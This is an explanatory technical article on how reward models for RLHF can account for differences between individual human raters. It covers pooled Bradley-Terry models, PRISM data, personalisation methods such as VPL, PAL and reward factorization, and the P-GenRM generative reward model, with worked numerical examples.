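# Modelling differences between human raters in generative reward models

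## What does a reward model lose when it treats all raters as one?

A reward model predicts how highly a person would rate a language model's response. Developers need one because training produces far more responses than people could judge. They collect a limited number of human judgments, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then use its output in place of further human judgments. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Reward models are also used in best-of-N sampling, a simpler method in which the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward.

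The judgments used to train a reward model come from many people, often thousands, and most training procedures ignore who gave which. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that the standard objective drops the rater's index. The resulting pooled model is trained on everyone's data as if one person had supplied it, and it fits an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the data. Researchers have tried several ways to account for individual raters. P-GenRM groups raters with similar preferences at evaluation time, while PEBS leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a small correction for each rater afterwards. Whether either is the right remedy depends on how the raters differ.

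### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula for pairwise choices that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The formula has no symbol for the rater, so each pair of responses has one preference probability, and the model treats disagreement between raters as noise around it.

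A scalar reward model outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, without any reasoning. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation, and a program extracts the score from the text. A well-known example is DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Given a prompt and some responses, it writes principles for judging the responses, then a critique that applies those principles, and finally a whole number from 1 to 10 for each response.

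Because the model samples its text, each run can produce different principles and scores, so repeated runs can separate responses that tie on the first. If two responses both score 7 on the first run, one might score 7, 8, 7 and 8 over four runs, and the other 7, 7, 6 and 7. The totals are 30 and 27, which breaks the tie. A scalar model would normally return the same score every time, so repeating it would not help.

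DeepSeek-GRM bases its written evaluations on principles that depend only on the prompt and the responses, although such principles could also reflect an individual rater's criteria. Its reinforcement learning stage rewards the model for giving the top score to the response labelled best in the data, so there is one right answer for all raters. Averaging over runs reduces the randomness in the model's own writing but does not account for disagreement between people.

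### Two raters, two kinds of error

In an invented example, two raters, Ada and Bo, score three responses to each of two prompts from 0 to 100, and the pooled model learns the mean of their scores.

| Prompt | Response | Ada | Bo | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | C | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | D | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | E | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | F | 30 | 70 | 50 |

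On prompt 1, Ada and Bo agree about the order of the responses, but Ada spreads her scores widely and Bo keeps his close to the middle. The pooled model therefore ranks the responses correctly but misses both people's scores by 10 points at each end. Fitting a straight line for each person, which is called calibration, removes this error completely. Bo's score is 0.5 times the pooled score plus 30, and Ada's is 1.5 times the pooled score minus 30. The multiplier is the slope (how strongly a rater's scores respond to the pooled score), and the added constant is the offset (the rater's baseline).

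Prompt 2 might ask for advice, with D blunt and F gentle, and Bo prefers gentle responses. The pooled model ranks D first, so best-of-N sampling would give Bo the response he likes least. Rescaling the pooled scores with a line of positive slope can't fix this, because it preserves the ranking; Raj states this as a formal proposition about his own method. A line of negative slope, 120 minus the pooled score, would reproduce Bo's scores on prompt 2 exactly but reverse the ranking on prompt 1. Bo needs his own ranking on some prompts and the common ranking on others, so the reward has to depend on who is asking.

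Ada and Bo have opposite preferences on prompt 2, and D wins only because Ada's scores vary more. If they had chosen between D and F instead of scoring them, each response would get one vote, and a Bradley-Terry model would fit a reward difference of zero. That is the same result as if both raters were indifferent, even though both have a clear preference. With 70 raters who agreed with Ada and 30 who agreed with Bo, the fitted difference would be about 0.85 in D's favour, and the minority's preference would only lower the model's confidence in the majority's.

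A method needs to calibrate scores when raters use the scale differently, and to change the ranking when their rankings differ. It can do either well without doing the other at all.

### Consistency, and changes in the rater

People also differ in how reliably they pick the response they prefer. Research on learning rewards from behaviour has long used a "rationality coefficient" to model this reliability, usually fixed at one value for everybody. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from simulations and a user study, that setting the coefficient too high can seriously degrade the learned reward.

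Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, put a coefficient of this kind inside the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing it as $c$, the probability becomes

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(c\,[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')\,]\big).$$

With a reward difference of 1, a rater whose coefficient $c$ is 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and a rater whose $c$ is 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. At $c = 0$ the rater chooses at random, and below zero the rater tends to pick the worse response. The coefficient and the reward were fitted together on 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a public collection of ratings by 1,500 people, with $c$ depending on traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Relative to baseline groups, being 55 to 64 years old raised the coefficient by 0.283, being somewhat familiar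 with language models raised it by 0.203, and being unsure whether one had ever used such a model directly lowered it by 0.079.

These estimates are based on traits, not on each rater's own record, so two people with the same profile get the same $c$. Liu and colleagues also used their held-out fifth of the data to choose training settings, and they report no comparison with a pooled model on held-out human choices. The coefficients seem to differ from zero, but it is not yet known whether they improve predictions of anyone's choices.

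Bo's choices agree with the pooled reward on prompt 1 and disagree with it on prompt 2, so a coefficient $c$ fitted to them would be near zero, as if he chose at random. In fact he is entirely consistent but has different tastes. Mild preferences would also produce a low $c$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, raises a related objection that one number per rater, fixed across contexts, is restrictive because the same person may judge some types of prompt reliably and others much less so.

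All of this assumes that each rater stays the same, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) question in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They propose that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could shift a rater's preferences, for instance towards responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. In their simplest model, a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state moves the preference probability by $\delta$. The average preference probability across the data then shifts by $f\delta$. Collecting more labels averages out random noise but does not reduce this shift, because it is always in the same direction.

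With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the fitted reward difference changes by about 0.12. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters.

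As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say, the numbers are illustrations. They measured no such effect in preference data. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and their planned pilot would test whether their measures of emotional style in model outputs work, but not what caused the style. The idea is plausible but untested. It matters here because a correction fitted to a rater's past scores relies on those scores to predict later ones. If Ada's scores fall over a long session, a single offset for her will be too low in the morning and too high in the evening.

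### PRISM and the value of knowing who rated what

Researchers can tell these differences apart only if they know which ratings came from the same person, and many preference datasets do not record this. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, notes that few datasets have the features personalised preference learning requires, and uses PRISM.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in November and December 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries and recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific. They included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, values and what they want from a language model, then held up to about six conversations on subjects of their own choosing, with instructions to make some of them personal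 or controversial. In the opening turn, up to four of 21 models answered the participant's message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored the slider position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn for the participant to rate. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, about 46 per person, each tied to the participant's pseudonymous identifier.

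Without identifiers, a researcher can't tell why response D in the table above received both a 90 and a 50. One person may be stricter than the other, or may dislike bluntness. With identifiers, the researcher can tell which explanation is right from Bo's other five scores. Identifiers also make a fair test possible, since a researcher can withhold some of a rater's scores, fit the correction on the rest and see how well it predicts the withheld ones.

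PRISM also contains real differences in ranking. Kirk and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and preferences differed even when the prompt was held fixed. They also asked which single model would please the most people. In the American sample, participants would rank that model first only 45% of the time when choosing between it and three others drawn at random.

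Kirk and colleagues warn, though, that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Participants also chose their own subjects, so most of them rated different material. A low average may come from a strict rater, or from someone who kept asking about abortion and getting refusals, and a per-rater offset absorbs both effects. The sample leans towards White, Western and educated people, and the responses are short and come from 2023 models, which were instructed to stay within 50 words.

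### Three measures of error

Pair accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model scores the rater's preferred response higher. Each prompt in the table has three pairs. The pooled model gets all six right for Ada. For Bo, it gets the three from prompt 1 right and the three from prompt 2 wrong, an accuracy of 50%.

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the typical distance between predicted and actual scores, with large misses counting for more. For Bo, the pooled model's errors are 10, 0, −10, 20, 0 and −20. Their squares average 166.7, so his RMSE is the square root of that, 12.9 points. Adjusting the pooled scores with the line that best fits his six scores, 0.2 times the pooled score plus 48, cuts his RMSE by 40% to 7.7 but leaves his pair accuracy at 50%. Predicting 60 for every response would also give a much lower RMSE than the pooled model, 8.2, even though it ranks nothing.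 RMSE can therefore fall a lot even when a model has learned nothing about what a person prefers.

Negative log-likelihood is the average, over all pairs, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the rater chose. Lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% to each response scores 0.69. If a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to three actual choices, it ranked two of the three pairs correctly, but the confident mistake raises its average to 0.84, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Halving all the reward differences changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, which lowers the average to 0.65 while pair accuracy stays at two out of three.

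Negative log-likelihood depends on a rater's slope, or on the consistency coefficient $c$, as well as on ranking. It does not depend on the rater's offset when the same rater scores both responses, because the offset is added to both scores and cancels in the subtraction.

### How far a general model gets on personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure how well reward models rank responses by an individual user's standards. It has 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about arts, lifestyle and society, with one question per user. For each question, the source dataset supplies a rubric, a short list of what the user wanted covered. A language model wrote the "chosen" response to satisfy the rubric and the "rejected" one to avoid satisfying it. PersonalRewardBench, which Ryan and colleagues drew from PRISM and the Chatbot Arena voting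 site in 2025, is a separate test set.

Human annotators then scored all the responses from 1 to 5. The chosen responses averaged at least 4.84 for meeting the rubric in every domain, while the rejected ones averaged at most 1.49. The gap was far smaller on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, where the chosen responses averaged 4.89 to 4.99 and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.72.

The best result was a pair accuracy of 75.94%, which Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached on the lifestyle questions. It scored 75.51% on society and 72.36% on arts. The models in this test saw only a question and two responses, not the user's profile, so the 75.94% measures how often a good guess about people in general happens to suit the individual. Raj, however, cites the figure as a sign that a single global reward model serves individuals badly, and Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that current models struggle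 with personalisation. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's profile and the true rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The difference, 23 to 25 points depending on the domain, is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the model loses by not knowing what the user wants, on questions built to make that matter.

The response pairs were built for the test, not chosen between by users, and a rejected response written to miss the rubric is probably easier to spot than a real second-best. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general quality. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the" and "of", picked the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time, so some of the accuracy above 50% may have little to do with anybody's preferences. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the pairs according to the main text,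 but an appendix lists Qwen2.5-32B as the writer. If the main text is right, the top-scoring model was judging responses it had written itself.

Adding up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the input lowered the accuracy of general reward models. Accuracy recovered when a separately trained model first inferred a rubric from those questions, and in many cases it exceeded the level reached without any user history.

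## In what ways can a reward model represent an individual rater?

To rank the same responses differently for two raters, a reward model needs some input that differs between them. This input could be each rater's survey answers, a few numbers fitted to their past choices, or a paragraph about what they like. The choice of input determines how much information a new rater has to provide before the model's predictions for them improve, and which differences between raters the model can express.

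### Demographic labels

The easiest way to represent a rater is by their answers to a background survey. The reward model treats a new rater like other people who gave the same answers, so it doesn't need any ratings from the new rater. This helps only to the extent that people with similar backgrounds have similar preferences.

Raj checked this on PRISM by comparing raters' fitted slopes and offsets with six traits: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. If offsets had a standard deviation of 10 points and raters fell into two equal groups, 1.8% would mean a gap of about 2.7 points between the group averages. Knowing a rater's group would reduce the unexplained standard deviation from 10 points to 9.9.

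Slopes and offsets describe how people use the scale, so background might still predict which responses they prefer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *P-GenRM* by prompting Llama 3.1 8B, with no further training, to judge which of two PRISM responses a rater had preferred. Its pair accuracy was 52.04% with no information about the rater and 52.96% with demographics. The standard errors are above half a point each, so the gain could be noise. Showing the model some of the rater's past choices instead of demographics raised accuracy to 56.24%.

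They also tested OpenAI's o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM, where demographics raised accuracy from 62.42% to 63.34% and the rater's own written instructions for how a model should behave raised it to 64.24%. A model trained to use demographics might gain more from them than a prompted one, but nothing here suggests that demographics could replace a record of the rater's choices.

### A hidden vector inferred from choices

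*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar et al., 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an early way to use such a record. An encoder network takes several pairs that a rater has labelled and outputs a vector $z$, whose numbers have no assigned meaning. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the reward becomes $r(x,y,z)$. The reward model is trained to predict other choices by the same rater, so $z$ is useful only if it captures something that carries over to those choices. The encoder can produce a vector for a new rater from a few choices, without retraining.

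The encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and training draws $z$ at random from the distribution they define. The random draw can be dropped after training. For example, the version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) then sets the spread to zero, so a rater always gets the same vector.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can stop using the rater vector $z$. Variational training penalises vectors that stray from a common distribution. If each rater has supplied only a few choices and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them without $z$, the loss is lowest when every rater gets the same uninformative vector. The encoder then has no effect, and the reward model is equivalent to a pooled one.

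To discourage the encoder from treating all raters alike, Kim and Kim add a fictitious partner for each rater, who makes the opposite choice on every pair. They train the encoder to give the two mirror-image vectors, as people who disagree about everything should have. They report less collapse and better predictions of preferences.

### Personal weights on shared features

A more structured record stores how much each rater cares about a common set of qualities. The reward for rater $i$ is

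$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i^1\,\phi^1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_i^J\,\phi^J(x,y),$$

where the features $\phi$ are the same for everyone and the weights $\lambda_i$ belong to the rater. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, both use this form. Nobody has to name the features in advance. A neural network learns them from choices labelled with the rater's identity, and for a new rater the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights.

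Learning features and weights together is difficult because doubling a feature and halving every rater's weight on it leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied a lot between training runs. They made training more stable by penalising large weights and by starting from a factorisation of the table of raters' choices, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the choices. The factorisation requires many raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters until every prompt had 50 sets of preferences.

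A new rater is also asked about the pairs for which the still-plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions. Fifteen questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

In a test with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 answers were used to fit the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained a GPT-4o response and a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This result is more impressive because the features came entirely from simulated raters. But some of the gain could come from the rewriting itself rather than from adapting to the particular volunteer. Responses adapted to another volunteer's weights would have been a useful control.

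Barreto and colleagues work out how a developer should spend a fixed budget of labels. With $m$ raters and $n$ labels from each, the main term in their bound on the gap between a model's error in training and its error across the population is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)},$$

where $W$ measures how much the error varies within a rater and $B$ how much it varies between raters. Extra labels from the same people reduce only the part that depends on $W$. If $W$ and $B$ are equal, 1,000 labels from 10 raters give a value about seven times as large as one label from each of 1,000 raters. A single label says very little about anyone's personal weights, though, so this is better read as a case for recruiting more raters than for asking each of them only once.

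The same analysis implies that if all raters agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more data. In experiments with language models, Barreto and colleagues found that such a model's advantage over a pooled model grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

### A mixture of prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from an older idea in psychology, the ideal-point model, in which people prefer whichever option lies closest to their personal ideal. A learned function $f$ places each response in a space, and the rater's reward is the squared distance

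$$r_i(x,y) = \lVert f(x,y) - f(a_i)\rVert^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^k\,p_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the rater's ideal point. Although PAL calls this quantity a reward, lower is better. The points $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are prototypes that all raters share, and the weights $w_i^k$ are never negative and sum to 1, so each rater is a weighted average of the prototypes. A second version, PAL-B, lets the prototypes depend on the prompt and replaces the distance with an inner product.

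For a new rater, PAL keeps $f$ and the prototypes fixed and fits only the $K$ weights. Before the rater has answered anything, PAL can use the average weights of the raters it was trained on.

Bo, from the earlier example, can be encoded in both ways. Suppose the model has learned two features, merit and bluntness, and that responses A to C differ only in merit and D to F only in bluntness. Bo's feature weights are (1, −1) because he likes merit and dislikes bluntness. As a mixture, he is 25% a blunt prototype at (1, 2) and 75% a gentle prototype at (1, −2), which puts his ideal point at (1, −1). For simplicity, this example assumes that $f$ leaves every point unchanged.

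| Response | Merit | Bluntness | Weighted features (higher is better) | Squared distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Both encodings put A first on prompt 1 and F first on prompt 2, as Bo does. No linear correction of the pooled scores could produce this result. With the feature weights, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that he picks F over D.

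The two encodings rank responses outside the table differently. A very gentle response at (0, −3) would get a weighted reward of 3, the best of all, but a squared distance of 5, as bad as D's. An ideal point can represent a rater who likes gentleness only up to a limit, whereas with weights on these two features, more gentleness always increases the reward.

The mixture is also more restricted. Every average of these two prototypes has a merit value of 1, so the model can't represent someone who cares only about bluntness, which the weights (0, 1) can. Weights can also record intensity. Ada's scores spread three times as far as Bo's, so her weights would be (3, 3). But the mixture has only one number to fit, so it should need fewer answers to place a new rater.

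Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, in a version of the dataset where a majority of raters always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter. With two prototypes, the larger PAL-B model reached a pair accuracy of 92.82% for raters in the training data. It reached 91.63% for new raters, using ten choices from each new rater to fit that rater's weights. An earlier personalised method, P-DPO, scored 91.04% for known raters but only 55.34% for new ones, about the same as its unpersonalised counterpart.

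In a test with two kinds of rater, ten choices were enough for a model with two prototypes to identify which group a person belonged to, but real raters are unlikely to divide so neatly.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared their own method with VPL and PAL on a more varied set of simulated raters. Each rater had two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as preferring concise or wordy responses, which makes 84 combinations.

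| Answers from the new rater | Reward factorization | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The text describes these figures as AUC-ROC, which measures how well the model separates preferred from rejected responses (50% is chance), but the table's caption calls them win rates. Either way, VPL does well with the first five answers but barely improves with more, while the feature weights keep improving.

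The setup probably favours the method that won, since a rater built from two separate traits is close to a weighted sum of features. The raters were also language models playing roles. When Zhang and colleagues trained VPL and PAL on real PRISM choices, both predicted held-out choices less accurately than an ordinary pooled model.

### A written persona

A generative reward model can represent a rater with a description in ordinary language. *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan et al.) uses a language model to infer a persona from a person's past choices, then adds it to the reward model's prompt. This method can describe a new rater from some of their choices without fitting any weights. The rater could also read and correct this description, unlike a hidden vector.

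Zhang and colleagues tried SynthesizeMe with the same untrained 8B judge that gained little from demographics. The persona raised its accuracy on PRISM from 52.04% to 54.70%, but showing it the rater's past choices instead raised it further, to 56.24%. With the 70B version, the persona did better, at 58.19% against 57.11% with past choices. A larger model may be better at writing the persona, using it, or both. But neither gap is large compared with the standard errors, so it is unclear whether the persona works better than the past choices it summarises.

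Zhang and colleagues object that a persona written once doesn't change, while people want different things in different situations, such as short answers while driving and livelier ones in casual conversation. P-GenRM therefore writes a new persona for each prompt and combines it with its own prototypes.

*PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) represents a user with numbers that remain readable, because each one scores how strongly the user's past writing matches one of 41 style labels, such as "formal", "concise" and "humor". The system then generates ten candidate texts and picks the one whose profile is closest to the user's. On a review-writing task with Llama 2 7B, this raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the review the person actually wrote, from 0.3139 to 0.3161. That gain is tiny, and it concerns how people write, which may well differ from what they prefer to read.

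### Predicting the spread of opinion instead

Some recent work on disagreement predicts what share of people would prefer each response, without storing anything about individuals. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write an explanation followed by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response B to response A.

The most accurate version learns from single votes by reinforcement learning. If the model outputs a probability $p$ that the vote is for B, and the actual vote is $y$ (1 for B, 0 for A), the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$. When 70% of people prefer B, the average reward is 0.79 for outputting 0.7 and only 0.70 for outputting 1, so the model does best by outputting the true share.

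On 1,000 test prompts, this training reduced the mean squared error of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 0.0764, a typical error of about 28 percentage points. The best untrained prompting method tested had a mean squared error of 0.1065. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the untrained model's confidence with a single number, reached 0.0839, so much of the improvement was possible by adjusting confidence alone. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, and simulated people may disagree in different ways from real ones.

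*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted ensemble of reward functions to predict how people's preferences are split. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. A single reward function can't match a split in opinion, because the share it predicts for each response is either 0 or 100%. If opinion is split 70 to 30, its squared error is at least 0.09.

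A small ensemble can come close to perfect calibration. If each of its $k$ reward functions copies the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error is at most $1/(4k)$, or 0.01 with 25 functions. But developers never see people's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general. They instead build an approximate one in steps, training each new reward model on the error left by the earlier ones. The resulting ensembles had lower error than the best possible single deterministic reward.

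A perfect forecast of the spread can be a poor forecast for one person. In the earlier group of 70 raters like Ada and 30 like Bo, that forecast gives Bo's choice of F over D a probability of 30%. The negative log-likelihood is 1.20, which is worse than a 50/50 guess.

The share of raters who prefer each response isn't enough to predict an individual rater's choices, because different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose two prompts each offer a blunt and a gentle response, and raters split evenly on both. Half of them might always prefer the blunt response and the other half the gentle one. Or half might prefer the blunt response on the first prompt and the gentle one on the second, while the other half prefer the reverse. A rater's choice on one prompt predicts the same choice on the other in the first population, but the opposite choice in the second. An ensemble calibrated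 to one population is equally well calibrated to the other, and only data that link several choices to the same rater can distinguish the two populations.

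## How does P-GenRM group raters into prototypes at inference time?

P-GenRM (personalized generative reward model) takes three past choices from a rater's record, writes a description of what the rater probably wants, and scores new responses against that description. It can then score the same responses again using the records of other raters with similar descriptions.

P-GenRM finds other raters with the help of user prototypes, which are the learned centres of clusters of similar descriptions. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba form the clusters in advance, so at inference time P-GenRM only looks up which cluster a new description falls into.

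### From three past choices to a score

The model's input contains a new prompt, two candidate responses, and three of the rater's earlier prompts, each with the response they chose and the one they rejected. It can also include criteria the rater has stated. In PRISM, these are the participants' written instructions and their ratings of how much attributes such as fluency and factuality matter to them.

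From this input the model writes an evaluation chain, in an order that the prompt template prescribes. It starts with a persona, which should contain only conclusions that the evidence strongly supports and that apply to the current prompt. Next come the criteria, with an explanation of what gains or loses marks. The model then gives each criterion a percentage weight, scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and writes out the weighted sum. A program extracts the two totals from the text. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and response $y$ scores $g_k(y)$ on it, the total is

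$$s(y) = \sum_k w_k\, g_k(y), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The weights in the table come from a published example in which a rater asked, "Can you recommend music?" The scores, which are invented, are for one response that lists songs and another that gives general advice about finding music.

| Criterion | Weight | Song list | General advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and specificity | 30% | 9 | 5 |
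| Factuality | 20% | 8 | 9 |
| Fluency and clarity | 15% | 7 | 9 |
| Creativity and depth | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Diversity of ideas | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Values and openness | 10% | 7 | 9 |
| Safety and tone | 5% | 9 | 9 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.7** | **7.2** |

The song list wins by half a point. With equal weights, the general advice would have won 7.6 to 7.4, so the result depends on how heavily the model weights helpfulness for this rater.

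The model has both responses in its input before it writes any criteria in the chain, and the template used in the first stage of training includes an instruction to set the weights in light of those responses. The model could therefore pick a winner first and choose weights to match. It also does the arithmetic in text, so an addition error carries into the score.

Zhang and colleagues tried using one to four past choices and settled on three, because accuracy stopped rising there. They draw the three at random from the rater's history, regardless of their relevance to the new prompt. Suppose Bo, the rater who prefers gentle advice, has made 20 past choices, five of them between blunt and gentle advice. A random draw of three includes none of those five 40% of the time, and the model then has no evidence that he dislikes bluntness.

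### One rater, two sets of criteria

Zhang and colleagues print one rater's preference analyses for two prompts to show how the persona and criteria change from prompt to prompt. They say they didn't cherry-pick the rater.

For the music request, the persona is a pragmatic music lover who wants usable detail. This rater had previously chosen replies that named artists and songs or asked a question to narrow the request. The table above gives the weights.

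The other prompt was "Are people really responsible for their immoral actions?" Here the persona is someone who likes concise, direct answers that admit uncertainty and set out opposing views. The weights are 30% for helpfulness and depth, 25% for factuality and nuance, 20% for fluency, 15% for philosophical engagement, and 5% each for values and safety. Philosophical engagement replaces creativity and diversity. It isn't one of the attributes PRISM participants were asked to rate, but P-GenRM can generate new criteria like this.

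The weights change modestly between the two prompts. Matched criterion by criterion, the two lists differ by at most 25 of the 100 percentage points, and helpfulness comes first in both. It's hard to know how much of this change is due to the prompt, because two chains sampled for the same prompt would also differ and the example has only one analysis per prompt. Several analyses of each prompt would show whether the weights vary more between prompts than within them.

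In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues present the chain as a way to replace opaque numbers with rewards that people can audit. According to the analysis of the moral question, the rater puts more importance on values when the topic is ethical, yet values get a weight of 5%, down from 10% for the music request. Part of the drop may be relabelling, because "openness" moved from the values criterion to the philosophical one. The mismatch between analysis and weight would not be visible in a scalar reward, but readers still can't assume that the weights follow from the reasons written above them.

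### Three stages of training

The order of persona first and criteria second came from the same o3 experiment that tested demographics. Asking o3 to write a persona before judging raised its accuracy by 1.6 points, to 64.02%. Adding the rater's written instructions and attribute ratings raised it to 66.17%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, as well as the 70B version, to work in the same way.

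The first stage is supervised. o3 writes evaluation chains from a rater's past choices and stated criteria. Zhang and colleagues filter these by rejection sampling, keeping only chains that pass a check, which is presumably whether the chain gives the higher total to the response the rater chose. Llama then learns to reproduce the remaining chains. Because there are only two responses to choose from, a chain with poor reasoning would pass such a check about half the time, so some of the remaining chains probably reach the right answer for the wrong reasons.

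The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends partly on the reasoning. The model now receives past choices without the stated criteria and has to infer what the criteria might be. A separate language model, acting as judge, compares the chain with the criteria the rater actually stated and gives it a process reward $PR$ between 0 and 1. The outcome reward $OR$ is 1 if the chosen response has the higher total and 0 otherwise. The two combine as

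$$R = 0.5\,PR + 1.0\,OR,$$

with a penalty of 0.1 for breaking the required format.

A correctly formatted chain that picks the right response earns between 1.0 and 1.5, while one that picks the wrong response earns at most 0.5. Good reasoning therefore never makes up for a wrong pick, and the process reward only affects the ranking among chains that made the same pick. The other weightings Zhang and colleagues tried gave lower accuracy, and using the process reward alone gave the lowest.

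The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several chains for the same input and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four chains receive rewards of 1.4, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.775, so the update makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. Other terms limit the size of each update and penalise drift from the starting model.

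For raters who never stated any criteria, a language model infers a list from their past choices, and the judge compares the chain with that list. The process reward then measures agreement between two models' inferences about the rater, which is weaker evidence than agreement with the rater's own words.

The outcome reward ignores the size of the gap between the two totals. A chain that scores the chosen response 7.7 and the rejected one 7.6 gets the same outcome reward as one that scores them 9 and 2. The reward also doesn't use the rater's slider scores. If Ada and Bo both prefer response A to response B, P-GenRM can produce identical totals for both raters even though Ada scored A at 90 and Bo scored it at 70. The totals would need a separate calibration step to predict anyone's ratings.

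In the third stage, Zhang and colleagues gradually increase the share of hard negatives, which are rejected responses that the model has difficulty distinguishing from the chosen ones. They also drop the process reward so that the model can explore more freely. Hard pairs are useful because GRPO learns by comparing sampled chains, and the model learns nothing from a pair when every chain gets it right and earns the same outcome reward.

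### Building the prototypes

To build the prototypes, Zhang and colleagues collect preference descriptions (persona and criteria) for many raters and prompts. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, converts each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The K-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into clusters. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The final centres are the first version of the prototypes.

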